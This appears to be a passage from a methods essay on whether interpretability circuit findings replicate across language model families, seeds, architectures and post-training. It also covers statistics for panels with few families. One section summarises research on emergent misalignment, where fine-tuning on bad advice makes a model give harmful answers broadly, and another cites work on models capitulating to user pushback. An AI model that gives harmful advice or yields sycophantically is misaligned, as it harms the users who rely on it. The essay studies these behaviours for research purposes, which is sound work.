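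Usama and Chang also disabled individual heads in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. They label four of the models MHA, but two of those, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, use GQA. With the labels corrected, the most influential head changed between 20% and 63% of the answers in the four GQA models, and 43% and 47% in the two MHA models. Under the original labels, the figures would be 43% to 63% for MHA and 20% for GQA, the opposite of Venkatesh's result, in which single heads matter more under GQA. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the highest score, and Venkatesh also found that ablating single heads in that model can have very large effects. Neither study isolates the effect of attention type.

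Pooling many families also has a drawback. Averaging over more families measures GQA's effect more precisely if the effect is the same in every family, but if it depends on the rest of the recipe, the average may describe no family. Venkatesh's five models that can do induction need 12.8 ablations on average, but the Qwen models need 2 to 6 and the Pythia models 22 to 28. König and colleagues call this a fundamental tension, because estimating the effect separately for each kind of recipe requires more models per family. Extra sizes help with this, though they can't explain why two families differ.

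### Different architectures, the same text

Researchers can separate the causes by choosing or training models that share more of the recipe.

| Comparison | What stays the same | A shared circuit could come from | A difference could come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two families | Usually the basic transformer design | That design, or overlapping web text | Anything the developers did differently, or the seed |
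| Two architectures trained on the same text | Text and tokenizer | The text or tokenizer | The architecture, or the seed |
| Two runs of one recipe | Architecture, text and tokenizer | Anything in the recipe | The seed |
| Two versions of one base model | The starting weights | Those weights | The post-training |

The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. Real comparisons are rarely as clean as those in the table.

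An early example of the second row is *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), which compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba is a state space model. Like the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, it carries information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a public text dataset.

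Mamba has no close counterpart to Pythia's MLP neurons, so the researchers compared features instead. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in this case 24,576 features per layer. They recorded each feature's activity over a million tokens and looked for its best match in the other model:

match for feature i = the highest correlation between feature i and any feature j in the other model

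They also measured how well Pythia matches itself.

| Compared with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same model, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The average of 0.74 is weak evidence that architecture matters much, because the method reaches only about 0.81 even when it compares a model with itself. Changing the seed lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only another 0.02.

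This is good evidence that most of these features don't depend on attention, but much weaker evidence that models trained on other text would have them. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, such as a digit or a suffix, and we should expect two models with the same tokenizer and the same training text to learn those. More complex features usually matched less well, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

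Wang, Ge and colleagues then used path patching to compare induction circuits. When token B follows token A in a transformer's input, one head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a second head uses that information to find B. In Mamba, most of the effect runs through the state of layer 17. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines A and B and writes the pair into the state one position after B. Both models store B under A and look it up later, but with different components and at different positions. The comparison was only qualitative, so there is no figure for circuits like the 0.74 for features.

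Models with different architectures can differ internally even when trained on the same text. Fu and colleagues' classifier could recover a number's last digit from the transformer but not from the LSTM.

### A dense and a mixture-of-experts model from one developer

The same logic applies to smaller changes of architecture. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) examined three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. The models come from three distinct training pipelines according to the abstract, but two according to the discussion. Two is the better count, because EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia 1B, and the Allen Institute for AI trained both OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B.

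| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | EleutherAI | Allen Institute for AI | Allen Institute for AI |
| Text, according to Xu | The Pile | DCLM, a filtered web collection | DCLM |
| Design | GPT-NeoX | Llama-style | Llama-style |
| MLP layers | Dense | Dense | 64 experts, 8 per token |

OLMo and OLMoE therefore differ mainly in whether their MLP layers are dense. Pythia differs from both in almost every other respect.

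Xu wrote the prompts so that every word is one token in all three tokenizers. This rules out differences in how the models split the prompts, which could have affected the number comparisons in Qwen and Llama. He then picked groups of heads by what they attend to, disabled each group, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from disabling random heads in the same layers. The table gives the most important group for each task and the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

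| Task | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "John gave a drink to" | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the other name, −18 |
| Supply a later year | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | No group has much effect on accuracy | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Continue a sequence | Heads for this task, −38 | Heads for this task, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
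| Recall who lives in which city | Heads for this task, after filtering, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

The −81 figure is less striking than it looks, because all the heads in that group are in layer 0, where disabling random heads causes a 58-point drop on average. This is also a reason to be careful with Venkatesh's layer-0 bottlenecks.

The bottom row of the table looks like an exception to Xu's conclusion that no two of the twelve results have the same leading group with a similar effect. Disabling the previous-token heads lowers OLMo's accuracy by 32 points from 79% and OLMoE's by 38 points from 91%, a loss of about two-fifths in each case. These two models are related, and their results agree more closely than any others in the table.

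On the other three tasks, OLMo and OLMoE rely on different heads despite their common training text and similar design. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models tend to build their circuits on previous-token heads. OLMo and OLMoE are the right pair for testing this, because training text is unlikely to explain a difference between them. But the pair has only one model of each type. Xu proposes training a mixture-of-experts model on the Pile and another dense model on DCLM. If the first relied on previous-token heads and the second didn't, that would support architecture over training data as the explanation.

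The difference between OLMo and OLMoE could also come from the random seed, since Xu had only one training run of each. In an earlier experiment with six runs of a 51-million-parameter model, he found that different heads performed induction in different runs. It is unknown whether the type of head also varies between runs of a billion-parameter model.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Repeated training runs show how much two models can differ by chance alone. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between Qwen and Llama is larger than the difference between two runs of Qwen.

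Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. They correlated the activity of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart in the other models. A similarly low overlap between Qwen and Llama neurons would therefore not be evidence that the two families differ. The shared neurons still seem to matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, reports that disabling universal neurons significantly worsens predictions and that over 80% of them remain universal from one training stage to the next.

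The 1–5% figure is consistent with the correlation of 0.76 between features in two Pythia runs, because two models can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, which a search for matching neurons would miss. The baseline for a comparison between families therefore has to use the same unit as the comparison. For attention heads, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) proposes comparing the attention scores between tokens, because these have the same form in every run, while head numbers don't correspond across runs. It also warns against treating a circuit from a model trained on data about a disease as a definitive account of that disease until the circuit has appeared in several runs.

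Differences between training runs can easily be mistaken for differences between model families. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how four runs of a small model respond to different patterns of tokens. The maps have very similar overall shapes, but in only two of the runs does a group of tokens split off from one part, the "spacing fin", during training. If these models had come from two developers, a researcher might well have looked for the cause in their training data.

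*PolyPythias* (2025) is the largest set of reruns for this purpose. It adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten at each of five sizes. The results were largely stable across seeds. A circuit that appeared in all 50 models would be a reliable product of Pythia's recipe, but it would still be evidence from only one model family.

There is no comparable set for Qwen, and retraining a large model from scratch costs far too much for outside researchers. They can experiment on small models instead. König and colleagues explain that such experiments can identify causes reliably because the researcher controls the recipe, but that the results may not hold for larger models or other recipes. Seeds may matter more or less at 8 billion parameters than at 160 million.

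### One base model, several kinds of post-training

A researcher can also start from identical weights and vary only the later training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this with three base models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examining the circuits that make each one refuse harmful requests. They trained each base model in three ways: on example answers (SFT), on answers preceded by written reasoning (Ra-SFT), and on pairs of better and worse answers (ORPO). They then patched activations between the harmful and harmless prompts in 256 pairs.

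| Base model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head dominates | One MLP dominates | Spread over MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly | Uneven, mostly MLPs | Spread evenly |
| Qwen3-8B | Mostly MLPs | Mostly MLPs | Mostly MLPs |

Each row shows what post-training does to a fixed set of starting weights. In Llama, head 25 works against refusal after all three kinds of training, but its effect is weaker under Ra-SFT (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15) than under SFT (−0.33). Under Ra-SFT, the MLP in layer 31 has by far the largest effect, at +0.90. The starting weights seem to determine which head takes part, while post-training changes how much it matters.

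MLPs dominate in every version of Qwen3-8B, but their role varies. The MLPs in the last layers promote refusal under SFT and ORPO, whereas under Ra-SFT the layer 31 MLP suppresses it, with an effect of −0.36. Even models that started from the same checkpoint can therefore have circuits whose components do different things.

The columns are harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between Llama, Gemma and Qwen to architecture, but these models also differ in pre-training text, tokenizer and developer. The nine trained models come from only three base models, so the comparison between architectures has just three cases. The rows also have a flaw. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training data only partly overlap with the data for the other two methods. Some of the variation is also noise. When the researchers ran one Gemma model twice under matched conditions,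 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

Post-training may matter less for number comparison than for refusal. Nguyen and colleagues were training the models to refuse, so it isn't surprising that the method changed how they refuse. But a base model can probably compare numbers before any post-training begins.

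## How panel studies report and handle related models

The nine trained models that Nguyen and colleagues compared came from only three base models. Other panel studies also have fewer separate origins than models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses six base models and their six instruction-tuned versions, all from Alibaba, Google or Meta. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, also tested twelve models, but they came from six laboratories, a difference that is lost if a summary gives only the number of models.

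### What papers count

Some abstracts count model families as well as models. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), a study of whether small models repeat a tool call that has just failed, describes its panel as six checkpoints from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At least three of the six therefore share a family with another checkpoint in the panel.

The number of families is harder to interpret because authors disagree about whether Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are one family or two. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) lists 95 models in 15 families and counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families. It also splits Gemma, Falcon and SmolLM by generation. Grouping the models by developer reduces the 15 families to 11, and 26 of the 95 models are Qwen models.

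*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's own answers affect its next ones, describes its 22 models as coming from four families. It counts "Qwen2.5 and Qwen3" as one family, though its table of models lists the two separately. Well over half of the 22 are Qwen models, which the phrase "four families" doesn't convey.

The choice matters most when one generation serves as a check on the other. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) examines what models learn from supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. It compares Qwen3 models of different sizes, then repeats the comparison with Qwen2.5, which it calls an additional family, and reports the same trend. The repeat helps rule out something new in Qwen3 as the cause, but it's weak evidence that the trend would hold in Llama.

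The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, such as the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 pairs in Li and Subramani's study, are even more closely related. If both versions have the same circuit, the main conclusion is that instruction tuning didn't change it.

Similar figures for twins can also be weaker evidence than they seem. With one of Li and Subramani's methods, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. These percentages don't show whether the circuits contain the same MLP blocks. Even a large overlap would be unsurprising, because Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, alongside 208 attention heads. A circuit containing a tenth of these components has about 23. If 22 of those are MLP blocks in both models, the two circuits must share at least 18 blocks, however each model does the task.

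### What authors say about relatedness

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies how models give in when a user pushes back, states the problem unusually clearly. Its panel has five Qwen models and three Llama models, and it warns that the Llama models "share a parent, so their differences understate what independent training runs" would show. Relatedness therefore affects estimates of variation as well as agreement. Three sizes derived from one model will probably look more alike than three sizes trained separately, so a reader who relies on them will underestimate how much a result varies with size.

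That study also found a difference between the two families. For each model, it compared the internal directions associated with four types of pushback, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same. The least similar pair scored between 0.25 and 0.51 in the Llama models and between 0.67 and 0.87 in the Qwen models, but two families are too few to tell which one is unusual. The paper concludes that mechanistic results from one family, including its own, generalize only to a limited extent.

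Chen and colleagues come closest to making a similar statement about Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They call the pair an intermediate case and treat relatedness as a matter of degree, not as a choice between "independent" and "same series". A count of families can't show this, because the pair has to count as either one family or two.

Disclosure can also be simple. *Written Once, Read Differently* includes both Qwen3-4B and a later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and explains that they share a base model. A reader might otherwise take the later release for a newly trained model.

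Other limitations sections discuss the number of models but not how they are related. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) studies heads that copy information from earlier in the text. It acknowledges that it has too few models to explain why these heads matter more in some models than in others, and says this would take several sizes from at least three families. It also notes that only OLMo and Qwen-7B have results from three random seeds, which is good practice because it lets the reader see which differences might be due to chance.

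### Twelve models from six laboratories

Frank's panel study separates models by how thoroughly Frank tested them. The study looks for a middle-layer head that triggers later heads to push the model towards refusal. Three models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, received a full analysis, including a test of whether the later heads depend on the earlier one. The other nine were only screened for candidate heads. Frank doesn't claim that the heads in different models correspond, or that the nine have the same complete mechanism.

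Alibaba supplies four models: Qwen2.5 at 7B and 72B, and Qwen3 at 8B and 32B. Google, Microsoft and Meta supply two each, and Mistral and Zhipu one each.

| | Models | Generations | Laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full analysis | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Screening only | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Whole panel | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Added by the screening | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The table counts Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 as two generations. The abstract correctly says that the screening covered nine additional models from six laboratories, but only three of those laboratories (Meta, Mistral and Zhipu) are new, and five of the nine models are related to the three that Frank analysed in full. At the invented correlation of 0.8 used earlier, the twelve models carry about as much information as 5.5 independent ones, which is close to the number of laboratories.

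The screening also produces a candidate in every model, because it selects the highest-scoring head from those it tests. The scores are still somewhat informative, since the best head could have had almost no effect. But "found in twelve of twelve models" would be a misleading summary, and Frank doesn't use it. The claim that one head triggers others rests on results from all three models tested, each from a different laboratory.

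Frank also compared three Qwen generations on 24 prompts about politically sensitive topics in China.

| Model | Refusals |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% |

These percentages correspond to one, eight, zero and zero refusals. If Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were equally likely to refuse, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the prompts are independent, which they may not be. On a larger set of 120 political prompts, Qwen3-8B refused 7.5%, and eight of its nine refusals were about Tiananmen Square. So the 33% may depend heavily on how many of the 24 prompts concern that event. Frank labels the comparison exploratory and uses at least 120 prompts for the main results.

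The comparison is still reasonable evidence that related models can differ. Developers can easily change refusal in post-training, so we should expect it to be among the traits least correlated between generations. The comparison isn't direct evidence about circuits, but it is a reason not to treat Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as a single model.

### Siblings and extra models with a stated purpose

Researchers sometimes need a related model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal state just before it answers a question predicts if the answer will be right. The main panel has one model each from Alibaba, Google and Meta: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. On two sets of trivia questions, a classifier that used Llama's internal state was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier given only the question.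 Llama's margin was 5.7 times Qwen's on one set and 2.2 times on the other.

Llama is also the largest of the three, so its size might explain the result. Kazei therefore added Qwen3-4B, which changed Qwen's margin by less than two points. Llama's 3 billion parameters fall between the two Qwen sizes, so size is an unlikely explanation unless it has a different effect in Llama. A model from a fourth developer would have been a worse control because it would have differed from Qwen in more than size.

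*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) tests whether a small model can stand in for a larger one, so it uses only siblings. It compares Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, which Meta trained separately from different starting weights. The paper avoids mixing versions of Llama because differences in training data and procedure would confound the comparison between sizes.

Papers can make these roles clear in how they present their results. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. Its main analysis uses the 8B version of Qwen3-VL, and an appendix tests other sizes under one heading and other families under another, so a reader is unlikely to mistake the 2B, 4B and 32B versions for three new families. For each new size, the paper searches for the heads again by the same rule and tests them on held-out examples, instead of assuming that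 the same head numbers apply.

Liu and Liu explain why each model is in their study of company filings. They used the base version of Qwen3.5-9B for the internal analysis because the tools they needed existed only for base checkpoints. They used three other Qwen3.5 models to test the effect of size, and one Llama and one Gemma model to test whether the result is specific to Qwen. They also report that an earlier Qwen model failed a preliminary test of ability, so they excluded it when interpreting one experiment. Without that information, a reader couldn't distinguish a model that lacks the effect from one that can't do the task.

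Extra models can also serve as a limited check. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether different operations use the same internal representation. They fully analysed Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, then used four more models only to test whether their main measure gave a result in the same direction. They state that all other conclusions come from the first two models. One of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, has the same developer as Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the check adds only three developers.

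Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a similar distinction to methods. In their software, CircuitKIT, they label six circuit-finding methods "stable" because they have tested them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They label seven others "research" because they have validated them only on GPT-2, with the task of completing "John gave a drink to". They describe their cross-model study as covering six families, which is a more useful figure than the number of checkpoints.

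Using models from several laboratories also helps in interpreting negative results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what models can report about their own computation, uses nine models from seven laboratories. The stated reason is that a single laboratory's post-training then couldn't explain a failure to find the ability.

### Accounting for families in the analysis

Suppose you want to use Bhardia and colleagues' panel to estimate the average score of the strongest head in number comparison. That head scores 0.37, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.22 in the four Qwen models, 0.23 in Llama and 0.08 in Gemma. The usual statistical remedies give the following results for these six scores.

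| Method | Average | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six independent models | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| One summary per family | 0.21 | −0.08 to 0.50 |
| Family-level random effects | 0.21 | −0.09 to 0.51 |
| Resampling whole families | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Leaving one family out | 0.16 to 0.27 | None |

The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each family and then analyse the averages. Qwen's four scores become 0.31, and the mean of 0.31, 0.23 and 0.08 is 0.21. The standard error is the standard deviation of the three averages (0.117) divided by √3, or 0.067. The interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean, so it includes zero. With six values the multiplier would be 2.57, but it is larger here because three values give a poor idea of how much families vary.

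Lin recommends averaging scores within each group as a first choice when the question is about the groups themselves. But averaging discards the variation within each group, and it gives Qwen's average of four models the same weight as Gemma's single score.

A random-effects model keeps the individual scores and splits each one into three parts:

score = overall average + family deviation + model deviation

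If τ² is the variance of the family deviations and σ² is the variance of the model deviations, the average of n siblings has variance τ² + σ²/n around the overall average. The analysis weights each family by the inverse of this variance. If families don't differ at all (τ² = 0), a family of four siblings gets four times the weight of a family with one model. If families differ a great deal and siblings hardly at all, every family gets nearly the same weight. In this panel, Qwen gets 38% of the weight.

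τ² and σ² are hard to estimate here, especially σ², which can be estimated only from Qwen. The estimates imply a correlation between siblings of about 0.74, but its rough 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.99. The method requires an estimate of how much the siblings should count, and the panel provides almost no information about that.

With so few families, the analysis can also miss real differences between them. For example, if there are three families of two models each, the true correlation between siblings is 0.5, and the deviations follow a normal distribution, the standard estimate of τ² will be zero or negative about one time in four. A researcher who accepts that estimate will conclude that families don't matter and go back to treating all six models as independent.

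*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret an estimate of the variance between model families. The paper studies probe directions, which are the directions in a model's internal vectors that a classifier uses to detect some property. It fits a random-effects model to seven models grouped by family, and the estimated family variance is at its lower limit. But 9.3% of the variation comes from the combination of family and prompt wording, so some wordings suit some families better. The non-Qwen models also received their prompts in a different format, so the effects of family and format can't be separated. The paper therefore treats its seven-model results as secondary to those from a simpler set of four.

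Resampling whole families, also called a cluster bootstrap, doesn't require an estimate of either variance:

1. Draw families at random from the panel until you have as many as you started with, allowing repeats.
2. Include every model from each family drawn, as often as the family was drawn.
3. Calculate the result for this new panel.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

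*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) uses this method for conversations between pairs of models. One of its comparisons has only five distinct pairings, with many conversations for each. Resampling pairings and then conversations made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling conversations alone. Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because a bootstrap interval for a simple average of five independent values is roughly a third narrower than the standard one.

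With three families, the bootstrap fails. One resample in 27 (3.7%) contains only Gemma, and the same share contains only Qwen. Each share is larger than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at either end, so the interval runs from the lowest family average to the highest. It looks much more precise than the interval from one summary per family, but only because the bootstrap can't produce a family unlike the three it already has.

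*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), a study of models that predict how individual people label text, uses two methods for this reason. The researchers resampled its 16 families of datasets 10,000 times. The six families of algorithms were too few to resample reliably, so the researchers repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different family each time.

Leaving one family out shows whether a single family is responsible for a result. Without Gemma, the average head score rises from 0.21 to 0.27, and without Qwen it falls to 0.16. The range of these averages isn't a confidence interval, because any two of them share a family, and it can't be used to predict what a fourth family would score.

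Leaving out one model is a weaker test if related models stay in. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) studies how certain tokens come to attract a disproportionate share of attention. It left out one model at a time, and the main estimate stayed positive every time, which supports its conclusion that no single model drives the overall effect. For one of the other measures, the interval included zero only when GLM-4 was left out. Ruling out that a single developer's models drive the overall effect would require leaving out all of that developer's models together.

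A stricter version tests predictions on families left out of the fitting. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) estimates a model's benchmark score from a small selection of questions. In one experiment, the researchers removed an entire family before fitting their method, then predicted its members' scores. They did this for five families in turn. Qwen had 58 or 59 models, and the others had about 20 each. If some Qwen models had stayed in the training data, the method could have learned patterns specific to Qwen and seemed to generalize better than it does.

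### Panels with three to six families

None of these remedies adds the missing families. Suppose a researcher predicts a positive effect, but each family is actually equally likely to show a positive or a negative one. With three families, all of them will still be positive one time in 8, and with four, one time in 16. It takes five families, all positive, to bring this chance below 5%. Adding more Qwen models doesn't change these figures.

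Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of about 50 clusters, and most circuit studies have far fewer. Lin suggests at least 20 for a stable random-effects analysis, and recommends resampling as a check on other methods rather than as a remedy for having too few clusters. When a study has fewer than five independent models, Lin advises treating the results as descriptive and not generalising beyond the models tested.

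Even a carefully calculated interval from three model families also has no clear population to describe. In a survey, an interval describes the population from which the researcher drew a sample. Researchers choose model families for convenience, not at random. They pick models whose weights are available, that fit on their hardware and that their software supports, so the same few families keep appearing.

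With three or four families, a plain description is therefore usually the better report. "The strongest head scores 0.22 to 0.37 in four Qwen models, 0.23 in Llama and 0.08 in Gemma" covers all six results and shows how they group. An interval from −0.08 to 0.50 conveys less, though it looks more rigorous. With five or six families, it also helps to repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time, and an interval can be worth giving if the researcher also reports the number of families and how they vary. Random effects and resampling are more appropriate for panels with many more families, such as the one in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, which includes models from 11 developers, though even 11 is few by the usual guidelines.

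A good disclosure needs little space. Imagine a study that looks for a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B, and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its abstract could say:

> We found the circuit in five of seven checkpoints. Those five come from two of the four developers, Alibaba and Meta, and we did not find it in the models from Google or the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each count twice, as a base and an instruction-tuned model. Qwen2.5 models generated part of Qwen3's training text.

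## What counts as independent replication across laboratories

Counting developers instead of checkpoints removes the most obvious double counting, but models from two developers can still share the cause of a circuit. Whether a second model is an independent test depends on the claim. The circuit in the first model may have rival explanations, such as the model's starting weights, its tokenizer, its training text or a mistake in the analysis. A second model tests the claim independently if it has the proposed cause and shares none of these rival explanations with the first.

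Suppose a circuit may be general or may come from the first model's starting weights, tokenizer or training text, and each of these four explanations starts with probability 0.25. As in the earlier invented example, a search for the circuit in another model succeeds with probability 0.9 if that model has the cause and 0.2 if it doesn't.

| Searches that succeed | General | Text | Tokenizer | Starting weights |
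| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model that shares only the text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Three models that share only the text | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One that shares only the text and one that shares only the tokenizer | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| One model that shares none of the three | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Finding the circuit in more models trained on the same text never makes it more likely that the circuit is general than that it comes from that text. But no single model has to differ in everything. If one model was trained on different text and another uses a different tokenizer, finding the circuit in both can weaken both the text and tokenizer explanations, unless either the text or the tokenizer alone would be enough to produce it.

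### From the same checkpoint to another architecture

The usual kinds of second test rule out different rivals.

| Second test | A match counts against | It leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same checkpoint, analysed again | A mistake or accident in the first analysis | Everything about the model |
| Another fine-tune of the same base model | The particular fine-tuning data | The base model's weights |
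| Another size in the same generation | One set of starting weights, one size | The text, tokenizer and recipe |
| The next generation | Whatever the developer changed | Whatever the developer kept |
| Another laboratory, overlapping text | The first developer's tokenizer and recipe | The shared text, the transformer design |
| Another laboratory with different text, tokenizer and recipe | The first model's text | The transformer design |
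| Another class of architecture | Anything specific to transformers | Whatever the models still share, often the text |

Tests lower in the table are usually stronger, but the order isn't strict. For example, finding a circuit in two transformers trained on different text can rule out shared text as the cause, but finding it in a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text can't. Most research doesn't use the stronger tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop in training, observes that most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint.

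*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* shows how much researchers can learn from fine-tunes of one base model. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on advice about extreme sports. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. All three also gave harmful answers on other subjects.

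For each copy, the researchers found the direction in its internal vectors that separates harmful from acceptable answers. They then patched each attention head's output from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the original in that direction. Out of 368 heads, the same three (heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18) were among the top five for every copy. Three random sets of five heads would share only about 0.001 heads on average (5³/368²), and only 0.014 even if they were drawn from just the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22, where all the top heads are.

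The researchers also replaced each copy's top five heads with the original model's versions while it wrote answers.

| Harmful answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned copy | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

These figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. In another test, the researchers moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers.

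The heads matter, and their overlap isn't a coincidence. But all three copies inherited them from the same base model, and the training configurations specify the same random seed. The study therefore uses three different datasets to test whether bad advice affects Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct through these heads, but it supplies only one case for a claim about language models in general. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether the heads would recur in other architectures or training seeds, and they call for independent training runs and new prompts.

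Retraining a model from scratch tests another possible explanation for a result, that it depends on the starting weights. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which Pythia models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. It uses nine additional runs of the 160-million-parameter model: three with a new random seed, three with the training text in a new order, and three with new starting weights. Accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with a different name moved all nine models towards the right answer. The dip is therefore not peculiar to one run, but all nine models share Pythia's training text and design, and the experiment tested behaviour, not circuits.

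The bottom of the table lists two teams' searches for familiar circuits in Mamba. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) partly explains how a 370-million-parameter Mamba model completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task it gets right about 96% of the time. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba's induction circuit stores its pair of tokens one position late, which they can't explain, and they saw the same delay in an early look at the name task. Since neither task requires the delay, its recurrence suggests that it comes from Mamba's design or training. However, the 370-million-parameter model was trained on the Pile, as Pythia was, so a circuit found in both could still come from the text.

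### Hidden links between laboratories

A model from another laboratory may be built from the first laboratory's weights. Nvidia built Nemotron-Nano-8B from Llama 3.1, so finding a circuit in both is closer to finding it in two fine-tunes of one model than in models from two laboratories. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen2.5 model on text generated by its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from a Llama model in the same way. These two models have different starting weights but the same teacher. A panel that added Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to these two would have models from three developers but only two lines of pre-trained weights.

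Text written by one model can also reach another laboratory unintentionally. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* gives the example of Sydney, the distinctive persona of Microsoft's first Bing chatbot. Microsoft gradually removed the persona, but people had already posted their conversations with it online. Models trained after April 2023 could learn from those conversations, and users can still get some of these models to imitate Sydney.

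Model-written text may also make models more alike by being less varied than human writing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that such text tends to favor the most typical patterns, increasingly so when each generation of models is trained on text from the last. Two laboratories that use the same model to write training exercises could therefore teach their own models the same few ways of solving them.

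Some links between models seem to be undisclosed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, which they describe as related, agreed on 97% of their shared errors. These figures don't establish what the link between the Google and Writer models is, but it would be unwise to count the two as independent. For models with open weights, researchers can also look for undisclosed links with Trace.

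### Similar answers and shared mistakes

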